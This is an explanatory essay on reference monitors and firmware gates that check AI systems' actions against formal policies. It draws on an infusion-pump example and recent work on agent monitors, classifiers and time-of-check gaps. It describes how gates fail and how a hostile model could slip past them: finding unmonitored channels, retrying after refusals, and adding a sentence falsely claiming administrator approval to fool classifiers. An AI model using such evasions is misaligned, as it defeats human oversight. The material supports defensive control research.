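# Reference monitors and hardware gates on AI system actions: enforcing a formal specification and securing the safety that was intended

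## What a reference monitor promises

A reference monitor is a small, trusted check that every relevant action in a computer system must pass before it takes effect. The monitor compares each action with a formal rule and either allows it or blocks it. Security researchers developed the idea around 1970 to keep users of a shared computer away from each other's data, and operating systems have contained versions of it for decades. Researchers now put the same kind of check between an AI system and the things it can act on, such as files, network connections or machinery. The gate is the point where the monitor checks a proposed action. Engineers can build a gate in ordinary software or in a device's hardware or firmware.

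If the monitor works and the model has no other route to the outside world, the rule holds even if the model is faulty, deceived or hostile. But the monitor enforces only the rule as written, and the outcome people care about can still go wrong while the rule holds.

### The malicious user

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted to run classified and unclassified work on the same computers, for users who held different security clearances or none at all. It contracted James P. Anderson's company to lead a panel of specialists on how to do this securely. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), identified the main danger as a "malicious user" with legitimate access who writes a program to take over the operating system. Existing defences kept outsiders out through guarded rooms, protected telephone lines and a single clearance level for everyone on the machine,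 but they did not stop an attack by someone already at a terminal. The Air Force coped by using separate computers for separate work and clearing every user to the highest level of data on the system. Anderson guessed that a real solution might cut the cost of running its classified systems by 20 to 40 percent.

Testing could not provide that solution. "Tiger teams", groups that tried to break into systems to expose their flaws, had succeeded in every attempt that the panel knew of. Anderson argued that even a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown, and that fixing the flaws a team found gave no assurance about the ones it missed. He wanted a design that someone could show to be secure.

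Anderson proposed the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, to data or to a device against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be pictured as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations, such as "read" or "write", in each cell. He used "reference monitor" for the concept and "reference validation mechanism" for the hardware and software that implement it, but most later writers use the first name for both. The idea drew partly on earlier work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning, which he credited in the supporting volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*.

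Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamperproof, because a person who can alter the check can make it approve anything. It must always be invoked, because security also depends on any programs that run without the check, and someone would have to examine those as strictly as the check itself. This requirement is now usually called complete mediation, meaning that no action reaches the world except through the gate. Finally, the mechanism must be small enough for analysis and tests to cover it completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. In the second volume, Anderson put this last requirement more strongly, saying that "small enough" in effect means that someone could prove the mechanism correct.

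A commercial system of the time, the Honeywell 635 computer, shows how the requirements work together. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But to read from a disk or print a page, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Anderson argued that GCOS III could not serve as the check itself, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse, and a number of successful break-ins had already shown that it could not protect itself. He thought a similar criticism applied to every other system on the market.

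*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial that turned the experience of the period into design principles, helps explain why size matters so much. People discover most programming errors by using the program, but they don't discover an error that opens a forbidden path, because ordinary users never try the path. Somebody has to find it by reading the code line by line, which is feasible only when there is little code. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended that a protection mechanism list what it permits and refuse everything else, so that a forgotten case ends in a refusal.

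These demands all concern the mechanism, not the content of the rule it enforces. Anderson himself described the mechanism as a way to contain programs while they run, not as a model of secure computing. Designers also need a formal statement of what "secure" means for their particular system. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposal for controlling high-risk AI actions, makes the same point about AI systems, treating the policy as an input to the reference monitor that the concept itself does not settle. The Air Force had less trouble than most because military classification rules already laid down who could see what, and they translated fairly naturally into a table of permissions. No comparable rulebook exists for most of what people might ask an AI system to do.

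### An infusion pump

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system reads a patient's chart and vital signs and sends commands to set the rate of an infusion pump, a device that pushes a liquid drug into the patient's vein. A firmware gate inside the pump checks each command before it reaches the motor. It allows a command only if the rate is at most 10 mL per hour and the total for the calendar day stays at or below 100 mL. The hospital wants to keep the patient from receiving an overdose.

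Suppose each command names a rate $r$, in mL per hour, and a duration $d$, in hours, and write $V$ for the volume that the pump has delivered since midnight. For a command that ends before the next midnight, the gate's test is

$$r \le 10 \quad \text{and} \quad V + r \cdot d \le 100.$$

At two in the afternoon the pump has delivered 85 mL. The AI system requests 10 mL per hour for one hour, which would bring the total to 95 mL, and the gate allows it. At three o'clock it requests the same again, which would bring the total to 105 mL, so the gate blocks the command. A request for 5 mL per hour for one hour would pass, because it would bring the total to exactly 100 mL. A request for 12 mL per hour for five minutes would fail at any time of day, even though it adds only 1 mL, because the rate is too high. When the last allowed command runs out and no new one passes, the motor stops.

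Each half of the test is a predicate, a true-or-false condition on the proposed action, the recorded history and the measured state. Here the action supplies $r$ and $d$, the record of past deliveries supplies $V$, and the pump's clock gives the day. The two predicates together form the specification, the formal statement of what the gate permits. When a specification governs the tool calls of an AI agent (a program in which a language model carries out tasks by operating other software), people usually call it a policy. A trace is the sequence of actions and events in one run of a system, such as the commands, decisions and deliveries of a single Tuesday.

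*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do security work, defines the monitor as a deterministic function of the event now at the gate and the trace so far, so the same event after the same trace always gets the same answer. If the specification admits the event after that trace, the function returns "allow". Otherwise it returns "deny" with a reason. The definition has the environment timestamp each event, so the AI system cannot get a command through by misstating the time. The pump needs the same protection, because enforcing its daily limit requires an accurate clock.

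Where the check runs affects who can change it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines hardware as the physical components of a system, and software as programs and data that a computer may rewrite while it runs them. Firmware is in between, consisting of programs and data stored in hardware, typically in read-only memory, so that nothing can modify them during execution. The hospital could impose the hourly limit in any of these forms. A motor geared so that it physically cannot exceed 10 mL per hour would be a very robust hardware check, but gearing cannot add up a day's total or detect when midnight has passed. A program on the hospital's server would be a software check, which would be easy to update and, for the same reason, easy to attack. The firmware in the example can do the arithmetic, and the AI system cannot rewrite it while the pump is running. However,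 NIST's definition covers only the period of execution. A manufacturer that can install new firmware between runs can change the rule, and an attacker may try to gain the same ability.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. In the pump, this includes the firmware, the processor that runs it, the clock, the component that counts the motor's turns, and the wiring that lets only the gate control the motor. It also includes the compiler, which translated the programmer's code into machine instructions, and anyone who can replace the firmware. As early as 1972, Anderson worried that a compiler could insert a "trap door", a hidden way past the controls, into a program whose source code looked flawless. The AI system, the server it runs on and the company that trained it are outside the trusted base, so the hospital needs to know nothing about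 them to rely on the two limits.

### From intended safety to the motor

Intended safety is the real-world outcome that the specification was meant to secure, in this case that the patient does not receive an overdose. The hospital turns its intention into a specification, programmers implement the specification as a check, and the check's decisions lead to a physical effect, the motor pushing drug into a vein. Each step can fail even if the others succeed, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

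| Step in the chain | Evidence that covers it | What the hospital needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Intended safety to specification | Validation: clinical evidence, expert judgement, trials in realistic use | Do these two limits keep this patient from an overdose? |
| Specification to implemented check | Verification: inspection, tests, mathematical proof | Does the firmware apply exactly these limits, in every case? |
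| Implemented check to physical effect | Hardware tests, calibration, tamper resistance, attestation | Does the motor move only on allowed commands, and deliver the volume that the firmware counts? |

Engineers have long separated verification from validation, and makers of medical devices have to do so. US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) slides on device design summarize verification as "I made the device correctly", meaning that the output of the design process meets the requirements that went into it. Validation shows that the device meets its intended use. The definition of design validation in the FDA's quality regulation, which RAPS's *The Medical Device Validation Handbook* reproduces, is more useful here because it requires objective evidence that the device's specifications themselves conform with what users need. Verification takes the specifications as given. FDA guidance reproduced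 by the consultancy RegDesk describes it as confirming by objective evidence that a product fulfils specified requirements, which a product can do even when those requirements are bad.

If a pump's specification limits it to 100 mL a day, a pump that loses its running total after a power cut would fail verification, because it could exceed the limit. It would pass if it always kept to the limit, even if 100 mL is too much for the patient. The specification gap is the set of behaviours that satisfy the specification but violate intended safety, and better programming cannot close it.

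Much of the strongest evidence about reference monitors covers only the middle step. A refinement proof, for example, is a machine-checked demonstration that every step of an implementation corresponds to a step its specification allows. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which code it is running, concerns the last step. It can show the hospital that the pump is running the firmware the engineers verified, but not whether that firmware is any good.

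Anderson's own plan for certifying a system had a similar scope. It called for proving that an ideal model of the system was secure, then demonstrating that the real system corresponded to the model. The plan assumed that the machine identified its users correctly, that guards and locks protected the premises, and that the hardware either worked or tolerated its own faults. He thought hardware faults had little effect on security apart from a few isolated incidents. That was reasonable for a program reading a file, which begins and ends inside the computer, but it is much less reasonable for a pump. If a worn part delivers 12 mL for every 10 mL that the firmware counts, the patient gets 120 mL on a day when the firmware counts 100 mL, even though the monitor has made no mistake.

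### Why the idea suits AI systems

Anderson assumed an opponent who could write and run any program on the machine. A defence against arbitrary programs cannot depend on who wrote them or why, so the design needs little change for AI systems, where the model takes the place of the malicious user. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) calls this the standard threat model and applies it to an AI agent's tool calls, with a monitor checking each call before the tool runs. The attacker can influence the instructions and data that reach the agent, and knows the tools, the policy and how often the tools fail. The attacker cannot bypass or disable the monitor, or rewrite the policy.

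A monitor can constrain a model's actions without anyone knowing the model's motives. This matters because nobody can yet infer those motives with confidence from the model's internal workings, and good behaviour in testing is weak evidence about a system that might behave differently elsewhere. The central theorem of *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* covers every sequence of actions that an agent might propose and assumes nothing about the language model. It does assume that the monitor intercepts every effect and reads each one correctly. *Containment Verification* (2026) offers a similar guarantee, which depends on a refinement proof and on the modelled boundary matching the real one.

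*Kairos* (2026), a monitor for AI agents, for example, encloses the model, its tools, its memory and any programs it starts in one isolated environment with a few fixed channels to the outside. Every outgoing effect must use these channels, whether it began as a tool call or as a script the agent wrote. This guarantees that, whatever the agent does, every effect that leaves the environment passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and no effect that the monitor refuses becomes visible outside. The trusted computing base consists of the isolation layer, the monitor and the host machine. One exception is the connection to the company that runs the model, which agents built on the largest models need. *Kairos* treats this connection as internal, on the assumption that the company is not working with the attacker.

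Developers can write rules into a model's prompt, the text that instructs it, but *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such rules meet none of Anderson's requirements. The model receives its instructions and the data it works on as a single stream of text and does not reliably separate them, so a sentence in a web page can compete with a sentence from the developer. Instructions can also be lost when the software condenses a long conversation. Whether a rule holds depends on the whole model, so there is no small piece of code to inspect. Li and colleagues infer that the monitor has to sit outside the model.

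A monitor's protection doesn't depend on a model's motives, but it can still depend on the model's abilities. A more capable system is better at finding a forgotten channel or a programming error, so a flawed monitor may offer very little protection against it. Anderson's requirement that the monitor be small therefore matters more than it did in 1972, when the people looking for flaws were human programmers with limited time. Saltzer and Schroeder had a related worry, that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can produce false confidence in the system as a whole.

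The monitor's inability to take motive into account is also a limitation. It checks effects one at a time and has no access to the plan behind them. An AI system trying to harm the patient could not exceed 10 mL in an hour or 100 mL in a day, but any command within those limits would pass, whatever the reason for it.

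## Which rules a monitor can enforce

A gate can enforce the infusion pump's two limits because the command and the day's record show whether the next action would break them. Many other rules require something to happen eventually or depend on what the system would have done in other circumstances. A monitor that observes a single run and can only allow or block each action cannot enforce either kind exactly. Since 2000, computer scientists have known roughly which rules such a monitor can enforce, and two papers from 2026 apply this work to AI agents.

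### Safety properties and bad prefixes

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) sets the boundary between rules a monitor can and cannot enforce. It covers every mechanism that observes a program's steps as they happen and stops the program when the next step would break the rule. These mechanisms include reference monitors, firewalls, and most protections in operating systems and hardware. They have no information about the program's future steps or about what the program would have done with different inputs.

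Schneider derived from this three conditions that a rule must meet for a monitor to enforce it. Whether a run complies must depend on that run alone. Once a run has broken the rule, no continuation may repair the breach, because the program could stop before the repair. Every breach must also be detectable after a finite number of steps, since a monitor cannot block a breach that takes an endless run to detect.

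A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property. The term is purely technical and doesn't imply that anyone is safe. A limit of 10 mL per hour is a safety property, and so is a lethal limit of 10,000. Write $P$ for the set of runs that the rule permits, $\sigma$ for a run, $\sigma_{\le i}$ for its first $i$ events and $\tau$ for any continuation. Then $P$ is a safety property if

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Longrightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \tau : \; \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P.$$

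Every run that a safety property forbids has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, that no continuation can make acceptable. For the pump, Tuesday's record up to the moment when the total passes 100 mL is a bad prefix, because nothing later on Tuesday takes the drug back out of the patient. A monitor enforces a safety property by blocking the event that would complete a bad prefix.

Engineers can build a complicated specification from simple safety properties, because running two monitors in sequence enforces both rules. A monitor for a stricter rule also enforces any looser one, but it blocks some harmless runs. For example, a monitor that never lets the pump move would enforce both of the hospital's limits.

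A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties, because blocking an action only helps if it prevents the next bad event. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Every violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing. The same problem would arise if the hospital required that the patient never go six hours without a dose. The gate could block every command from the AI system, and the six hours would still pass. To meet that rule, the pump would need a component that gives doses without waiting for a command, and the hospital would have to trust that component too.

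AI agents face many events that a gate cannot refuse, such as test results and human decisions. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, study an agent that patches software, tests it, obtains a person's approval and deploys it. One of their rules is that the number of deployments never exceeds the number of approvals. The monitor enforces it by counting unused approvals and subtracting one for each deployment. A harder problem is that an incident may freeze all releases after a rollout has started. If nothing can interrupt the rollout, the new version goes live during the freeze. Gu and Zhu found that safe deployment requires a step that the monitor can still refuse after the rollout begins, which a two-phase rollout provides. Without such a step, the monitor would have to refuse the rollout at the start, because events beyond its control could complete the violation.

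### The pump's daily limit as an automaton

Schneider also described a machine for enforcing safety properties, which he called a security automaton. It has a state, which summarizes the run so far, and a table of permitted transitions. Before the program takes a step, the automaton checks for a transition from its current state that matches the step. If there is one, it allows the step and updates its state; otherwise, it stops the program. One of his examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. Two states are enough for this, "no file read yet" and "file read", and the second has no transition for sending.

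The pump's automaton needs numbers in its state. Let $D$ be the current date, $V$ the volume in mL charged to that date, and $E$ the time at which the last allowed command ends. Each input is a triple $(r, d, t)$, where the AI system supplies the rate $r$ and the duration $d$, and the pump's trusted clock supplies the time $t$. To keep the arithmetic simple, this version blocks any command that would run past midnight. For each input it does the following:

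1. If the date of $t$ is later than $D$, set $D$ to the new date and $V$ to 0.
2. Allow the command if $0 \le r \le 10$, $d > 0$, $t \ge E$, $t + d$ is no later than the next midnight, and $V + r \cdot d \le 100$. Then set $V$ to $V + r \cdot d$ and $E$ to $t + d$.
3. Otherwise block the command and leave $V$ and $E$ as they are.

| Clock | $V$ before | Command | Decision | $V$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
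| Tuesday 14:00 | 85 | 10 mL/h for 1 h | allow | 95 |
| Tuesday 15:00 | 95 | 10 mL/h for 1 h | block | 95 |
| Tuesday 15:05 | 95 | 5 mL/h for 1 h | allow | 100 |
| Tuesday 17:00 | 100 | 1 mL/h for 1 h | block | 100 |
| Wednesday 00:00 | 100, reset to 0 | 10 mL/h for 1 h | allow | 10 |

Some of these conditions are easy to forget. Without $t \ge E$, two commands could run at once and together deliver 20 mL per hour. If the gate accepted a negative rate, the AI system could lower the counter and restore allowance that the patient had already used. Anyone who can set the clock forward by a day can make another 100 mL available. The pump needs to store only three numbers to enforce these conditions. Schneider's automata may have infinitely many states in theory, but he expected the rules of real systems to need only modest storage.

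Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers a similar rule, under which a payment assistant may send each recipient at most a fixed sum $c$ per day. The gate allows a payment $v$ to recipient $k$ on day $w$ only if $s_{k,w} + v \le c$, where $s_{k,w}$ counts the amount already sent to $k$ that day. Each day has new counters, so no counter ever decreases.

That detail affects whether people can check the specification before using it. A basic check is whether a rule can ever block anything, since a rule that cannot is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can answer this question in every case if rules may use two counters that go both up and down and may test them for zero. A program can answer it if counters only go up and rules compare them only with constants, given a few further restrictions on how the rules interact. A gate could enforce either kind of rule, but engineers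 can fully analyse only the more restricted kind.

### Payments that need a confirmation

Suppose a company wants every payment its AI agent makes to be followed by a confirmation. A run that ends in an unconfirmed payment hasn't broken this rule for good, because the confirmation may still come. No finite run is therefore a bad prefix, so the rule isn't a safety property. Schneider considered a similar rule, that a customer who pays must receive the service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else until it has served the customer, but it can't make the seller provide the service.

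A monitor that can do more than halt a program can enforce some rules of this kind. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert new ones. The paper requires a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the effect of any run that already obeys the rule. A monitor that can only halt the program meets both requirements only for safety properties. The paper proves that edit automata can meet them for a larger class, which contains every safety property and some rules about what must eventually happen.

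The payment rule belongs to the larger class. When the agent tries to pay, the edit automaton holds the payment back until the agent issues the confirmation, then releases both together. If the agent never issues the confirmation, the automaton never releases the payment.

Ray argues that gates on AI agents lack this power because many of the agents' actions are irreversible. His gate must answer each proposal at once by allowing it, blocking it or replacing it with another action. If the first proposal is a payment, a transparent gate must allow it, because the agent may go on to confirm and so comply with the rule. But if the agent stops after the payment, the rule is broken and the gate cannot recall the money, so the gate is not sound.

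His Theorem 1 turns this into an exact boundary. It allows the gate to consult a fixed list $\Pi$ of true-or-false facts, which it assumes are always right. A good prefix is a finite run that contains no bad prefix. For any rule $P$ that at least one run satisfies, the theorem reads:

$$P \text{ is enforceable} \iff P \text{ is a safety property and } \mathrm{Good}(P) \in \mathrm{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi].$$

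A rule $P$ is enforceable if some deterministic gate of the type Ray defines is sound and transparent for $P$. $\mathrm{Good}(P)$ is the set of good prefixes of $P$, and $\mathrm{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi]$ is the class of rules whose good prefixes such a gate can recognise with its own machinery, which consists of finitely many control states, some memory cells and counters. $\mathcal{T}$ denotes the tests that the gate can perform on them.

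One direction of the proof is by construction. If a machine can recognise the good prefixes, the gate can run that machine and block exactly those actions that would produce a bad prefix. The gate then stops every bad prefix and never blocks an action in a compliant run.

For the other direction, suppose a gate enforces $P$ but $P$ is not a safety property. Then some forbidden run $x$ has no bad prefix, so every finite beginning of $x$ also begins some permitted run. Suppose a system proposes the actions of $x$ to the gate one by one. At each step, the events so far, together with the proposed action, begin a permitted run, so transparency forces the gate to allow the action. The gate therefore allows all of $x$, which contradicts soundness, so $P$ must be a safety property. The gate itself is then the required machine, because the finite runs it passes without interference are exactly the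 good prefixes. Ray shows that neither making random decisions nor replacing actions lets a gate enforce a rule that isn't a safety property.

The theorem is sound, but irreversibility only partly explains it. An irreversible payment can wait in a queue, and the monitor *Kairos* keeps effects from becoming irreversible until it releases them. The edit automaton loses its advantage because Ray's gate has no queue. Many real actions do need an immediate answer, because the next step depends on the result. If the confirmation is a receipt from the bank, the bank won't issue it until it has the money, so a payment queued until the receipt arrives would wait forever. But a queue works well when the confirmation comes from a manager.

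Designers can often replace an unenforceable rule with a stricter one that is a safety property. "No payment without prior approval" and "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed" both have bad prefixes. The second rule still lets one payment go unconfirmed forever, but no more than one.

### Rules that compare several runs

Schneider's analysis also excludes rules that cannot be checked by examining one run alone. His example was information flow. A program leaks a secret if a different secret would have changed its output, and a single run contains only one secret and one output. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave a general theory of such rules, defining a hyperproperty as a condition on the whole set of runs that a system can produce.

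Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, apply the idea to an AI scheduling assistant. A user asks it to find a time for a team meeting and permits it to share which slots are free. The assistant can also read why the other slots are busy, and its choice of slots must not depend on those reasons. For any two runs $t$ and $t'$, the purpose rule is

$$\mathrm{low}(t)=\mathrm{low}(t') \,\wedge\, D(\mathrm{hi}(t))=D(\mathrm{hi}(t')) \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t))=\alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t')).$$

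Here $\mathrm{low}$ is the request and other ordinary input, $\mathrm{hi}$ is the full calendar, and $D$ picks out the part that the user agreed to share, the free and busy slots. The assistant sends $\mathrm{obs}$, and $\alpha$ keeps only the features that matter, such as which slots it offers and to whom. Two runs with the same ordinary input and the same free and busy slots must therefore lead to the same offer.

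Suppose slots 10 and 11 are both free. In one run, a busy slot elsewhere in the calendar holds an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same busy slot holds a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Each message offers a free slot and contains nothing secret. But if the assistant always behaves this way, a colleague who knows the pattern can infer the interview from an offer of slot 11.

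A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any such violation. Any run compared with itself has matching requests, free slots and offers, so a system that only ever produced that run would comply with the rule, and an alarm on that run would be false. This is true of every run, so the monitor can never raise an alarm, even on two runs that together violate the rule.

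The proof depends mainly on its definition of a false alarm, which covers any run that an innocent system could have produced. The result doesn't apply if false alarms are acceptable. A monitor could then block every message once the assistant has read the reasons, which would prevent leaks but also block nearly all the useful messages. An auditor could instead run the assistant several times on calendars that differ only in the reasons, and compare the offers. But language models vary from run to run even with the same input, so a difference may be due to chance, and Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of samples can settle the question for every possible agent.

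Withholding the reasons for busy slots is often simpler. An assistant that receives only the free and busy slots cannot base its offers on anything else in the calendar. A gate can enforce this, since "the assistant never reads the reason for a busy slot" is a safety property. But the assistant then also loses legitimate uses of the reasons, such as seeing that the user could easily move an appointment.

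Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models as judges of the scheduling violation. Each judge checked the assistant's actions one at a time in 30 trials, three for each of ten variants of the scenario. Eight judges never blocked anything. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in three trials, but it also did so in one of 30 harmless trials, so its blocks probably reflect general caution. All nine judges blocked an obvious violation, forwarding data to an outsider, in every trial. When the same models saw both runs side by side, eight flagged the violation in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick in 17. The single-action results are as expected from the proof, since no judge had the evidence it needed. The paired results show that most of these models can use the evidence when they have it, but the paper reports no trials with harmless pairs, so the rate of false alarms in paired judging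 is unknown.

Another of their experiments tested a failure that a monitor of single runs can catch. They gave an agent built on the model Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable by itself, but the user had consented only to a limited total. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the stated purpose, there were 20 failures, a difference that chance could easily explain. With a guard that added up the disclosures, there were none, and this guard blocked nothing in 120 control runs. It works like the pump's daily counter. The 22 failures are evidence that checking each action without keeping track of earlier ones is inadequate, but they don't show how often agents break purpose rules.

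The paper has little evidence on that question. In 80 trials, the hidden reasons never affected Claude Sonnet 4.6's offers, which puts the rate of leaks below 3.7 percent with 95 percent confidence for that task. An early analysis had reported a significant leak, but it relied on a program that counted a word in the messages, and the slots on offer were identical. Pandey and colleagues also examined the designs of six existing safeguards for agents, without running them, and found that none compares runs.

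### Predicates that only a classifier can judge

Ray's theorem assumes that every fact the gate uses is correct. The pump's gate can read the requested rate directly from the command, but many useful predicates can't be read directly. One of Ray's examples is a rule that an assistant must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. The gate can easily compare an address with the list, but whether a text contains personal data depends on its meaning. For that, the gate has to rely on a classifier, a program that scores each email on how likely it is to contain such data, and it blocks emails that score above a threshold. The gate can enforce the threshold perfectly and still let personal data out, because the classifier sometimes gets the score wrong.

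The classifier can miss a violation or flag a harmless action, which leads to a false block. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks. For each tolerated miss rate $\beta$, there is a lowest achievable false-block rate, and these pairs form a curve that Ray calls the frontier. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, the best decision rule divides the probability of the available evidence if the action were a violation by its probability if the action were harmless, and blocks the action when this ratio is high enough. No combination of classifiers that use the same information can improve on the frontier. That requires new information, such as whether an instruction came from the user or from a web page.

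Because violations are usually rare, even a good classifier can produce mostly false blocks. Imagine an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are violations, and a classifier with a 5 percent miss rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate:

$$10 \times 0.05 = 0.5 \text{ misses a day}, \qquad 9{,}990 \times 0.01 \approx 100 \text{ wrongful blocks a day}.$$

The gate blocks about 109 actions a day, and only 9 or 10 of those blocks are correct. With so many mistaken blocks, a reviewer may start approving the blocked actions by habit. The gate also misses about one violation every two days, or about 180 a year.

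These figures assume that violations are accidental. A hostile system can try again after each refusal. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be $1 - 0.95^n$, which passes one half at the fourteenth attempt. A capable attacker would do better to look for wording that the classifier handles badly. Ray gave the classifiers text with one short sentence added, which claimed that an administrator had already approved the request. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rates of 8 of the 11 classifiers by 20 to 60 percentage points.

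Thresholds also discard information when a rule depends on several uncertain facts. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* describes an agent about to send an outside service a text based on two earlier messages. A classifier gives one message a 0.45 probability of containing a company's confidential information, and the other 0.25. With a threshold of 0.50, both pass. But the probability that at least one is confidential may be as high as 0.70, depending on how the two are related, and would be about 0.59 if they were independent. The paper's monitor computes an upper bound on the risk of the whole run without assuming independence, and compares that bound with a single limit. The monitor may block more than it needs to, because the true probability in this example could be as low as 0.45. The bound also depends on the assumption that attackers cannot influence the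 classifier's errors, which is hard to meet, as Ray's added sentence shows.

Statistical methods can set a threshold that keeps the expected miss rate below a target, if future violations resemble those in a test sample. Ray tried this with 23 language-model classifiers on 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacks. With a target of 5 percent, the method made every classifier block everything. Even a perfect classifier would have had this result, because each trial used about half of the attacks to set the threshold, and 17 or 18 examples are too few to certify a 5 percent miss rate. At the more informative target of 10 percent, a classifier based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1 percent of the attacks but blocked 78 percent of the harmless tasks.

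Tests on a fixed set of actions leave out how the agent reacts to being blocked. Ray describes two agents that behave identically without a gate and look identical to the classifier. After a block, one stops and the other proposes a new violation, so the same gate has to block more actions from the second agent. Records of ungated runs would not show this difference. He therefore also ran an agent with gates in place, for 949 tasks in each condition. Without a gate, attacks succeeded in 4.7 percent of runs. A strict gate cut this to 0.4 percent, but it blocked 78 percent of the agent's calls, and the agent completed 18 percent of its tasks, down from 25 percent. A milder gate blocked 12 percent of calls and reduced successful attacks to 3.2 percent, a drop that could have been due to chance.

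Even when a refusal is correct, the agent usually tries again, and each new proposal takes another call to the model. Gu and Zhu prove that a monitor that blocks only what it must at each step can cause far more refusals over a whole task than a stricter monitor that is equally safe. In their deployment example, the agent may run the tests and the security scan in either order, but it tends to deploy too early once the tests are done. If that tendency is strong enough, a monitor that requires the scan first will interfere less overall.

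## Building a hardware or firmware gate that cannot be bypassed

A monitor can enforce the infusion pump's two limits, but the limits protect the patient only if the motor cannot run unless the gate allows it. That depends on how the gate reads each command, how the pump is wired, and who can change the gate's code. Engineers also have to plan for what happens to the patient when the gate blocks a command.

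### One command, from request to motor

Suppose the AI system on the hospital's server requests 10 mL per hour for one hour. The request reaches the pump as a string of bytes, which the gate first parses into this pump's fixed form of two whole numbers, the rate in tenths of a millilitre per hour and the duration in minutes. Here they are 100 and 60. If a message has a missing field, an extra field or a number out of range, the gate rejects it without guessing what the sender meant. The rest of the pump must read the two numbers in the same units as the gate. If the motor's driver read the rate as tenths of a millilitre per minute, the command would pass the check and the patient would receive the drug sixty times too fast.

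Next the gate reads the trusted state, which consists of the volume $V$ counted for today, the time $E$ at which the last command ends, and the clock. The AI system must have no way to write to any of these. The gate then evaluates the predicate, and if the command fails, the line to the motor stays off. If the command passes, the gate first adds the planned volume to $V$ and only then switches the motor on. A power cut between those two steps would leave $V$ higher than what the patient has received, which is safer than leaving it too low when the danger is an overdose.

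A refused command leaves $V$ unchanged, but it still belongs in the log. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026), which presents a framework for attaching monitors to AI agents, separates attempts from completed effects for this reason. A monitor that counts a forbidden attempt as a permanent violation will refuse every later command, including safe ones. Resetting the monitor after each refusal would be worse, because it could erase history that the rule needs, such as the day's total.

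Some actions are whole programs, which are harder to check than two numbers. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for an AI agent that writes control scripts for a trapped-ion experiment, in which electric fields hold charged atoms and molecules in place while lasers manipulate them. The gate is ordinary software and has run on a real apparatus, with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. It screens each script for forbidden calls, then runs it in a simulator that lists every hardware operation the script would perform. The gate compares each frequency, amplitude and voltage with the limits the operator has set for that device. It blocks the script if any operation exceeds its limit, and sends the script to a person if a device has no limits set. These checks protect only the equipment, and the gate does not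 judge whether the experiment is sensible.

The simulator can miss a dangerous voltage when a script's next step depends on a measurement. It always returns a count of zero photons, so it follows only one branch of the script, and voltages set in other branches do not appear in the list. The gate rejects scripts that branch on a measurement in an obvious way, but indirect wording can get past that screen, and the apparatus may then perform a run that the gate did not check. Checking every branch quickly becomes impractical, since twenty measurements with two outcomes each give more than a million paths.

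### The gap between check and use

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to AI agents, which may check a mailbox or bank account in one step and act on it in a later one, after somebody has changed it. The pump could have the same flaw if the gate checks a command in memory that the AI system can still write to. The system could store a rate of 10, wait for the check, and replace it with 100 before the motor's driver reads it. The gate therefore has to copy the command into its own memory, check the copy, and release that same copy.

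The state can also change in the gap. If $V$ is 85 and two commands for 10 mL arrive together, two parallel checks could both read 85 and pass, and the patient would receive 105 mL. Ferrando proves that a gate prevents every violation under four conditions. Every effect must pass through the gate. Checks and effects must happen one at a time, so that each check uses the true record. The gate must reject every effect that would break the rule. A rejection or a failure of the monitor must stop the effect. The proof is a short induction, because the record starts within the rule and each release keeps it there.

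Few tools for AI agents meet the second condition. After an agent that operates a web browser looks at a page, its model takes seconds or longer to choose an action. The page may change in that time, but the browser applies the action anyway. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) attributes the problem to browsers' lack of a single operation that both checks a page and acts on it.

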